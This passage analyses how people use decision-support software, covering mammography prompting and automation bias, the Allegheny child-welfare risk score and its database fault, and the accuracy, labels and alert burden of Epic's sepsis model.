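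Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that several different processes can end in the same missed cancer. They therefore objected to describing readers as complacent or too reliant on the tool, as an investigator who saw these figures might, because such words presume a cause, and often a fault in the user.

A reader may stop searching early because the tool has not marked the film. Or the reader may notice a faint, worrying shadow and dismiss it because the tool has not marked it, thereby using the tool for diagnosis, against its instructions. Both fit the usual idea of over-reliance.

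In a third process, which is harder to see, a reader who expects prompts may become less cautious about borderline shadows at the first look. This breaks no rule, because the reader never changes a decision from "recall" to "no recall". The change can even be reasonable, because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls, and if the tool adds some, readers are under pressure to cut others.

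In a fourth, the reader has too much to process. Explaining away false prompts takes time and attention away from the rest of the film. When a correct prompt appears among several obviously false ones, the reader may dismiss them all and miss the cancer by relying on the tool too little.

Training can warn readers about the first two processes, but it works less well if readers don't notice these processes in themselves. Of the 20 readers in the prompted experiment, 10 completed a questionnaire, and 4 of those thought the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Telling readers to disregard blank films also has a drawback, since blank films do carry information. A stricter procedure might require readers to write down a decision before seeing any prompts. This would make it harder to drop a finding later but would not help if the first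 decision was already less cautious, and the extra work could worsen the overload.

The trial's forms recorded what readers marked and decided but not where they looked, so the critique can't establish which process was at work. It does show why "over-reliance" is too vague to guide a repair, since the word restates the error without explaining it.

Some repairs involve the software instead. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled the reader and the tool as two components that can each catch what the other misses. The chance that both miss a cancer is

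P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if they tend to miss the same cancers. If each misses 20% and their errors are unrelated, both miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same cancers, both miss 20% and the tool has added nothing. A designer may therefore do more good by tuning the tool to cancers that readers find hard than by raising its average accuracy. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues also suggest not repeating prompts on features the reader has already marked, which would reduce the overload.

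### Experiments with newer AI

Newer AI systems often give a score or category for how suspicious an image looks, so readers who treat the output as a second opinion are no longer misusing it, but wrong advice can still mislead them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

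These gaps overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also cautions that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, since the researchers made up the AI's suggestions. Experience protected readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study, whereas the prompts harmed the strongest readers most in the UK trial. Both findings can hold because years of practice are not the same as skill at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and Dratsch and colleagues did not measure what each reader would have found alone.

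A 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. In its test set of 60 mammograms, the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also fixed their eyes on the images less often. This eye-tracking evidence, which the UK trial's paper forms could not provide, supports, at least in part, the idea that readers cut their search short.

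Lower sensitivity does not always mean worse judgement. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of them with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. But specificity rose from 67% to 86%, and the radiologists' score on the City group's measure of ability rose from 0.48 to 0.61.

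The radiologists mainly changed their threshold for recall, shifting towards the AI's. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening and gave a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. Whether the shift was harmful depends on how one weighs 23 fewer cancers found against 71 fewer healthy women recalled. About half the women in this sample had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in a real screening programme, where the trade-off would be very different.

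People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. The study found that the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, though readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the threshold chosen for it produced more false alarms, and the readers corrected only some of them.

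### What the large trials test

The biggest test so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

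Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

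The 12% reduction in interval cancers in the AusDoc headline is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Together with the higher sensitivity, this is good evidence that the whole arrangement worked at least as well as two radiologists.

This result is evidence about the outcome, not about how radiologists interacted with the software. The two groups differed in the software, in how many radiologists read each examination and in what those radiologists saw. The gain could come from accurate AI marks, from giving the second radiologist only the riskiest examinations, or from both. Even with an overall gain, radiologists could have overlooked some cancers because of a low score. Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of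 cancer, but their listed outcomes do not include comparisons by reader and by whether the software was right, which revealed the opposing effects in the UK trial.

Other arrangements reduce the interaction by having the AI read separately, so that people see its opinion mainly when they settle a disagreement. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, AuntMinnie reported, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) included the settling of disagreements in an experiment with British readers, and found one reader plus AI no worse than two human readers on sensitivity or specificity. In its survey, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Such answers can't show whether readers gave the AI's opinion the right weight in any particular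 case.

To measure the interaction within a screening programme, researchers could hide the AI's marks from the radiologist in a random share of examinations and keep everything else the same. They would still have few informative cases, since MASAI produced only about 175 interval cancers and the software will have flagged some of them. Laboratory experiments avoid this shortage by including more cancers and wrong advice than routine screening does, but this changes how people read mammograms. The radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recalled 81% of the cancers before they had any AI, whereas the original screeners had recalled 61% of the same cancers in routine work.

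## A child-welfare risk score shown wrongly: when people corrected a technical fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced thousands of wrong risk scores on real calls about children who might be in danger. This gave researchers many cases of wrong advice from ordinary work. Hotline workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported, so they appear to have compensated for the fault. It is less clear whether they noticed that anything was wrong.

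### How the hotline used the score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that helps workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Workers must send allegations of abuse for investigation, so the score matters mainly for suspected neglect. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), a worker takes the call, can look up the family in the county's records, enters the details and then receives a score. The process takes about half an hour.

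Two models produce the score. One estimates the chance that a child will later be placed in care away from home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the report for "mandatory" investigation. The worker can still recommend closing the report, but a supervisor has to approve.

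The models use hundreds of items from public records, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and mental health care. The fault was in the live database queries that fetched these items. Some returned 0 when the true value was higher, so the score might be calculated as if a parent with several earlier cases had none. The workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. The records were intact, and anyone who opened them could see the true history.

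### Comparing the shown score with the correct one

The fault created a natural experiment because it changed the scores workers saw, much as a researcher might have done deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker saw with a score recalculated later from corrected inputs. They excluded reports that had no score and those on which workers had no discretion, leaving 11,802 reports and 27,575 records, one for each child in each report.

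Errors were common but mostly small. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a slightly different sample of 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 in a follow-up also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The score shown was right in 2,458 of them, too low in 5,836 and too high in 2,652. In discussing the reports that should have carried the mandatory flag, they note that only 10% of cases were wrong by more than 5 points.

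Workers treated reports with the same shown score differently, so they were not simply following the tool. Among reports with shown scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. They also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were that low.

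The investigations of underestimated families seem to have been worthwhile. In the same 11-to-15 range, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the rest. However, an opened case does not prove that a child was in danger, because it reflects another official's judgement, which may draw on the same records.

The results for the mandatory flag look similar, but the evidence is much weaker. Workers and supervisors sent 66% of flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 wrongly flagged reports in their sample. If the 2020 sample contained a similar number, the 9-point difference amounts to about four reports.

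Workers also did less to correct scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that had correctly received the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, and that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

### Correct decisions without noticing an error

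Suppose the tool shows a score of 12 for two families, but the correct scores are 12 and 17. A worker who followed the score would treat them alike. A worker who spotted the error would be more likely to investigate the second family, but so would a worker who never looked at the score and judged from the call and the records. The comparison therefore rules out blind obedience, but it cannot distinguish a worker who corrected the tool from one who ignored it.

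There is some evidence that workers did not ignore the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall share of reports investigated stayed at around 45% when the tool was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory flag. The rise began in the month of deployment. In the follow-up, the researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the tool existed.

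The flag can't explain much of this rise, because the fault removed it from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it. Workers investigated the reports missing the flag about as often as those that showed it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the unflagged reports still had fairly high scores, and that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. The three-hour training session that came with the tool could have had the same effect.

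Cheng and Chouldechova tried to separate the influence of the score from that of the case. Among reports shown with the same score, workers were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate those whose score was too low. The gap fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and the people involved. More than half of the original gap therefore reflects differences that a worker could have seen without suspecting the tool. The remaining 12 points may come from the county's records, or from things the caller said that never entered the data.

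The paper's estimates also suggest that the score had only a modest influence. For senior workers, each extra point on the shown score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, after adjusting for the features of the case. At that rate, a 3-point error would change the chance by only 2.4 percentage points. Much of the protection against wrong scores may have come from workers giving little weight to any score, correct or not.

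Small effects can add up. As an illustration, if the 5,836 low scores were 3 points too low on average and the 0.8-percentage-point association is causal, the fault would have prevented about 140 investigations (5,836 × 3 × 0.008), even though workers as a group seemed to compensate for it.

Fogliato and colleagues ran a better test by comparing families with the same correct score, some of whom had a wrong score on the screen. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for families whose displayed score was too low than for others with the same correct score. If the low scores had misled workers, these families should have been investigated less often. The odds that an investigation led to services or reopened an earlier case were also higher for them, which suggests that they were at greater risk than their correct scores indicated.

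A likely reason is that a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is already zero, so the fault mainly affected families with something on record. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other features of the case, which confirmed that the errors were not random. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not simulate it on older reports. The main weakness of the natural experiment is that the fault selected families who already differed from the rest, whereas a researcher would have chosen at random which scores to falsify.

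For wrongly flagged reports, the same comparison points towards automation bias. Workers investigated them more often than unflagged reports with similar correct scores, and those investigations led to services less often. This is compatible with the drop from 66% to 57%, because staff may have resisted a wrong flag more than a right one and still investigated more families than they would have without it. With 41 reports, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the design of the flag, which made closing a report harder than investigating it.

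Some differences between the displayed and recalculated scores reflect newer information rather than the fault, because the county's records changed as cases developed. For example, a different person might be listed as the suspected perpetrator by the time of the recalculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these differences had little effect. The recalculated score is what the model should have produced, so treating it as the child's true risk would assume that the model was a good fit.

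### Access to the records

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the result partly to the workers' access to the call and to the original records. The score and the worker's own search drew on the same stored history, but only the automated queries retrieved it wrongly. If the screen had replaced the records with a summary built from those queries, even a careful worker would have seen the same false zeros that were fed into the model. If someone had entered the history wrongly, the mistake would have affected both the score and the worker's search. Access to source data therefore protects against errors in retrieval and calculation, but much less against errors in the source data itself.

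Access only helps if people use it, and the hotline workers had time to do so. The order of their work may also have helped, because they gathered information about the family before they saw a score, much as some radiologists study the films before checking the computer's prompts. No one has tested whether the order made a difference here.

The tool showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues see two possible effects of showing the inputs as well. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family with a long file might have discovered the fault. But workers given a neat list of inputs might also have decided they no longer needed to open the file, and then the false zeros would have misled them more.

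The fault lasted about two and a half years, and workers did not discover it through their decisions on individual reports. A worker who sees a low score for a worrying family can decide that the model has missed something, investigate and move on. That decision may be right, but the software team does not learn from it that a query is returning zeros. An automatic check that compared a sample of live inputs with the stored records could have revealed the problem much sooner.

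### Experience from before the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues also thought it might matter that many workers had learned the job before the tool existed and could interpret the records themselves. They left open whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who had started later and 49 temporary staff.

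They found no sign that experience helped. On reports without a mandatory flag, an investigation was more likely when the score was too low than with a correct score at the same level. The difference was 13.8 percentage points among senior workers, 14.8 among junior workers and 14.0 among temporary staff, which makes a large advantage for senior workers unlikely. Junior workers did follow the score slightly more closely, with the chance of an investigation rising by 1.1 percentage points for each point on the score, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. Access to the records is therefore the more plausible of the two explanations, but the study could not test it directly because every worker had that access.

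### A fault that looked like bias

The fault also distorted the evidence about how workers treated different families, and could have led an investigator to conclude that workers held Black families to a different standard. Before the repair, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same shown score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores for white children were more often too high. Once they accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points. This shows that workers applied the same standard only if the recalculated score measures risk equally well for both groups, which recalculation cannot establish.

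The repair could similarly mislead an investigator into thinking that workers had come to trust the tool more. With the same adjustments for case details, the link between the shown score and the chance of an investigation was about three times as strong after February 2019 as before. But a repaired score agrees better with the family's history, so even workers who never looked at it would appear to follow it more closely. A simple before-and-after comparison is even less reliable because the county had also introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019).

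### What workers did with the scores

Decision records show what workers chose but not why. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny hotline, observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors. They found that workers' reliance on the score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the data and what they believed the tool could do. It also depended on pressure from the organisation and on workers' awareness that the model predicted something different from what they had to decide. After five years of use, the tool was still a source of tension for many of them.

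A worker may therefore reject a score without thinking that anyone has miscalculated it. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to a family's present situation. The worker was disagreeing about which facts should count, and would have disagreed even if every input were correct. Such a disagreement could still protect a family from a wrong score, just as noticing a missing record would.

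In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they rarely changed a decision to match the score. They did not object to algorithms in principle. If the Allegheny workers behaved the same way, they would have paid little attention to scores of 11 to 15 anyway, so the result for those scores could be explained without assuming that the workers spotted errors.

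A tool can be useful even when workers seldom agree with its score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied whether child-protection workers had a similar tool. Those who had it did not investigate high-scoring children more often, yet harm to children fell. Later hospital visits showed that these workers had shifted their investigations away from children at lower risk, though in ways the score did not capture. Measuring only how often workers agreed with the tool would have missed this benefit.

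### The tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, which describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm within two years. The county's 2019 page described the predicted outcome as placement in foster care. These outcomes differ because placement also depends on officials' decisions, and a child can suffer harm without entering care.

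Researchers disagree about the tool's effect on racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues found that its introduction left the disparities largely unchanged, while Rittenhouse (2026) found that it reduced them in both investigation decisions and rates of removal from home. Fogliato and colleagues also estimated that if the tool's score alone had determined which reports to investigate, 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others would have been investigated. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, respectively.

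Another dispute concerns how long a family's history should count. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses human rights data, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Department of Justice became concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Repairing the queries does not resolve this concern, because it is about how the model uses accurate records. Recalculating the scores cannot resolve it either, because that method treats the model's own output as correct.

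## The Epic sepsis alert: a weak model, poor data or too many alarms

In Allegheny County, researchers checked the displayed scores against the model. Other researchers have tested the model behind Epic's widely used sepsis alert by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses.

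More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and treatments in the electronic record. When the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis, and they decide what to do.

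### Why most alerts were false

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

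The AUC summarises the model's performance across all possible alert thresholds, but staff see only the alerts generated at the threshold their hospital has chosen. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that setting, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value). Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that sepsis occurred in 7% of stays and that the model generated alerts on 18%.

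In 1,000 stays, then, about 70 patients had sepsis and 180 triggered an alert. Roughly 23 of those alerts were right and 157 were false, while 47 patients with sepsis triggered none. (The rounded percentages make the share of correct alerts 13% rather than 12%.)

Some of these false alarms would occur even with a much better model, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 56 correct alerts and 93 false ones, so 38% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same model with the same error rates produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct.

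A positive predictive value of 12% is weak evidence of a bad model. Comparing the model with an alarm that goes off at random in 18% of stays is more informative. That alarm would catch 18% of sepsis cases and be right 7% of the time. Epic's model caught 33% of cases and was right 12% of the time, which is better than the random alarm but not by enough to make it a dependable warning.

Alert fatigue cannot explain these figures, because they describe alerts that the scores would have triggered but that staff never saw. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the 2021 study excluded stays in which the score could have sent staff an alert.

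### Five possible causes

Several explanations for the poor scores remain, and each leads to different predictions. Alert fatigue could still add to the harm once a hospital turns the alerts on.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Poor model fit | Accuracy varies with the mix of patients, and another model does better on the same records |
| A training label that differs from clinical sepsis | The same scores look accurate under one definition of sepsis and inaccurate under another |
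| Late or missing records | Accuracy improves when researchers correct the inputs and rerun the same model |
| Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicions | Accuracy falls when researchers discard scores calculated after staff ordered tests or treatment |
| Alert fatigue | Staff respond less often to correct alerts after receiving many false ones |

The label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, explains that Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if their record contained a diagnosis plus either a sepsis-specific order or a completed nursing entry. Epic trained the model to flag these patients six hours before they met that definition. Singh objected that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently, which makes billing diagnoses a poor guide to who has it, and that Epic had set the onset at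 the moment a clinician intervened. The model was thus trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, and clinicians miss some cases. The two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores from a later version of Epic's model with three standard definitions of sepsis. The scores covered 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Since the scores were identical, the definitions account for the whole difference. The gap between Michigan's AUC and Epic's was larger, at 0.13 to 0.20, which suggests that something besides the definition contributed to it.

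### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen) and antibiotics well before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the model uses these orders from the record as inputs, the score may rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis, and the resulting alert gives the doctor no new information.

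Kamran and colleagues looked for this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers measured the original model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
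| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC in the first row looks excellent because it includes scores calculated after sepsis had set in, when a warning is useless. In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Two teams could therefore report very different AUCs for the same model without either making a mistake.

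Kamran and colleagues attribute the final drop partly to the model's use of clinicians' orders and partly to the scarcity of data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two causes, they built a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

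That comparison weakens the popular conclusion that Epic's model merely copied doctors. A model with no access to doctors' orders lost 0.09, so much of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost probably reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis early. The remaining 0.06 could reflect Epic's use of orders that doctors placed because they already suspected sepsis, although the two models differed in other ways. Either way, the alert was little help to a doctor who did not already suspect sepsis.

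### Were the hospital's records to blame?

Santoro (2026) cites the Michigan result in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* as an example of good software given bad information. According to Santoro, staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late or in fields the model could not process, and the same record would have misled a clinician equally.

Singh, who co-wrote the study, instead blamed how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. Santoro's point about clinicians also fits poorly with Kamran and colleagues' finding that Michigan's staff usually acted before the patient met the criteria. Their early action does not prove that the record was complete, because they could also examine the patient, but they were clearly not as badly informed as Santoro suggests.

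Epic released a revised model in 2022, which made a better test possible. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan. The revision did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Both versions drew on the same hospitals' records, so poor records alone cannot explain why the original did worse.

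The comparison doesn't settle what happened in 2018 and 2019, because its records date from 2023 to 2025. The sites had also tuned the revised model on their own past data, which may have helped it handle local record-keeping habits. Testing Santoro's claim directly would require correcting the old inputs and rerunning the original model, as researchers did with the Allegheny scores. Neither Kamran and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues did this.

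Late data does cause one clear problem, because the revised model needs a blood count result to give a reliable score in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before such a score was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at Michigan. A faster laboratory could reduce these shares. The exclusion also leaves many of the patients who became ill soonest out of the revised model's AUC.

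More evidence points to poor model fit. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Record-keeping might also differ between those hospitals, but together with the head-to-head comparison, the pattern makes the model a more likely cause than the records.

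### What the revised model improved

Epic changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the local tuning at once, so the better results show that the original could be improved, but not which change helped most. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that a recent meta-analysis of the company's tools had relied largely on studies of first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging the new version by old results, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the revision.

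The revised model depends less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the sepsis definition used to train the model. Their summary, which reports no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, is therefore too generous.

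The new label may also set the onset too late. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model could therefore raise an alert several hours before that onset but after a good doctor would have started antibiotics.

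The revised model still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that, when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the revised model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss many more cases.

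The measured burden of false alerts also depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. Counting each stay once gave 6 false alerts for every correct one. Checking each hour whether sepsis followed within the next 8 hours gave 24. The second count is closer to what a nurse on a ward would see.

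Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for 8 hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, useful ones. Muting meant to prevent alert fatigue can therefore keep staff from seeing a useful warning.

### The same alert with a pharmacist

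MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, got better results from the original model. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, studied 598 emergency patients there in 2019. The hospital assigned each patient to one of two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. In one group, a score of 5 or more flagged the patient on the department's shared patient list and notified a pharmacist. In the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

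Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Fewer of them died in hospital (4.6% against 8.0%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Showing the alert evidently changed care, so a model with mediocre accuracy can still be useful if the right person receives the warning and knows how to respond. The study doesn't show how much the flag alone contributed. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics, patients in the alert group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 in the other group. A pharmacist can speed up that step directly, whereas a flag for the doctor affects it less obviously. A third group with the flag but no pharmacist would have helped to separate the flag's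 effect from the pharmacist's.

The way the alert was delivered doesn't alone explain the contrast with Michigan either. MetroHealth used the alert only in its emergency department, after running it silently for nine months. Tarabichi reports that 27% of alerts were right in that silent test. The figure isn't comparable with Michigan's 12%, because the test covered patients with suspected infection and the outcome it measured was death or at least three days in intensive care.

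The model does not always perform well in emergency departments either. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when the model was used. MetroHealth's result is good evidence about its own combination of alert, staff and setting, but weaker evidence about other hospitals.

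### Reading override rates and treatment times

An override is a decision to dismiss an alert or not act on it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. This figure needs some caution because it is second-hand and the same article wrongly presents AUC values as the share of cases found. But it helps show why a high override rate is hard to interpret.

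In the Michigan example, 23 of the 180 alerts were correct. If staff act on 13% of the 180, they respond to 23 alerts. Clinicians with perfect judgement would choose the 23 correct ones, while exhausted clinicians who responded at random would catch about 3 of the 23 patients with sepsis. Both groups would have an override rate of 87%. If a hospital reacted to this figure by ordering staff to accept more alerts, the first group's decisions would get worse.

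To tell the groups apart, investigators have to sort the overrides by whether the patient had sepsis and whether treatment had already started. In MetroHealth's silent test, only 54% of alerts came before the patient received antibiotics, so staff could have dismissed many of the rest without delaying treatment. The overrides that matter most are overrides of correct alerts about patients whom nobody had begun to treat.

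Even a cluster of those would not prove alert fatigue, since staff might have misjudged the same patients on their first day with the system. Fatigue means that the same staff respond to fewer correct alerts as false ones accumulate. If they also respond to fewer false alerts, they may only have raised their threshold for acting, like Woods's users who adjust how readily they accept a computer's advice. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, recommend that hospitals monitor override patterns and time to action alongside patients' outcomes, which would provide some of the necessary data.

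Time to treatment can be misleading too, because when measured from arrival it includes waiting that has nothing to do with the alert. MetroHealth also measured the time from the alert to the order for antibiotics, which was 0.6 hours when staff could see the alert and 1.4 when they could not. Staff can also shorten treatment times by giving antibiotics to almost everyone, but about the same share of patients received them in both groups.

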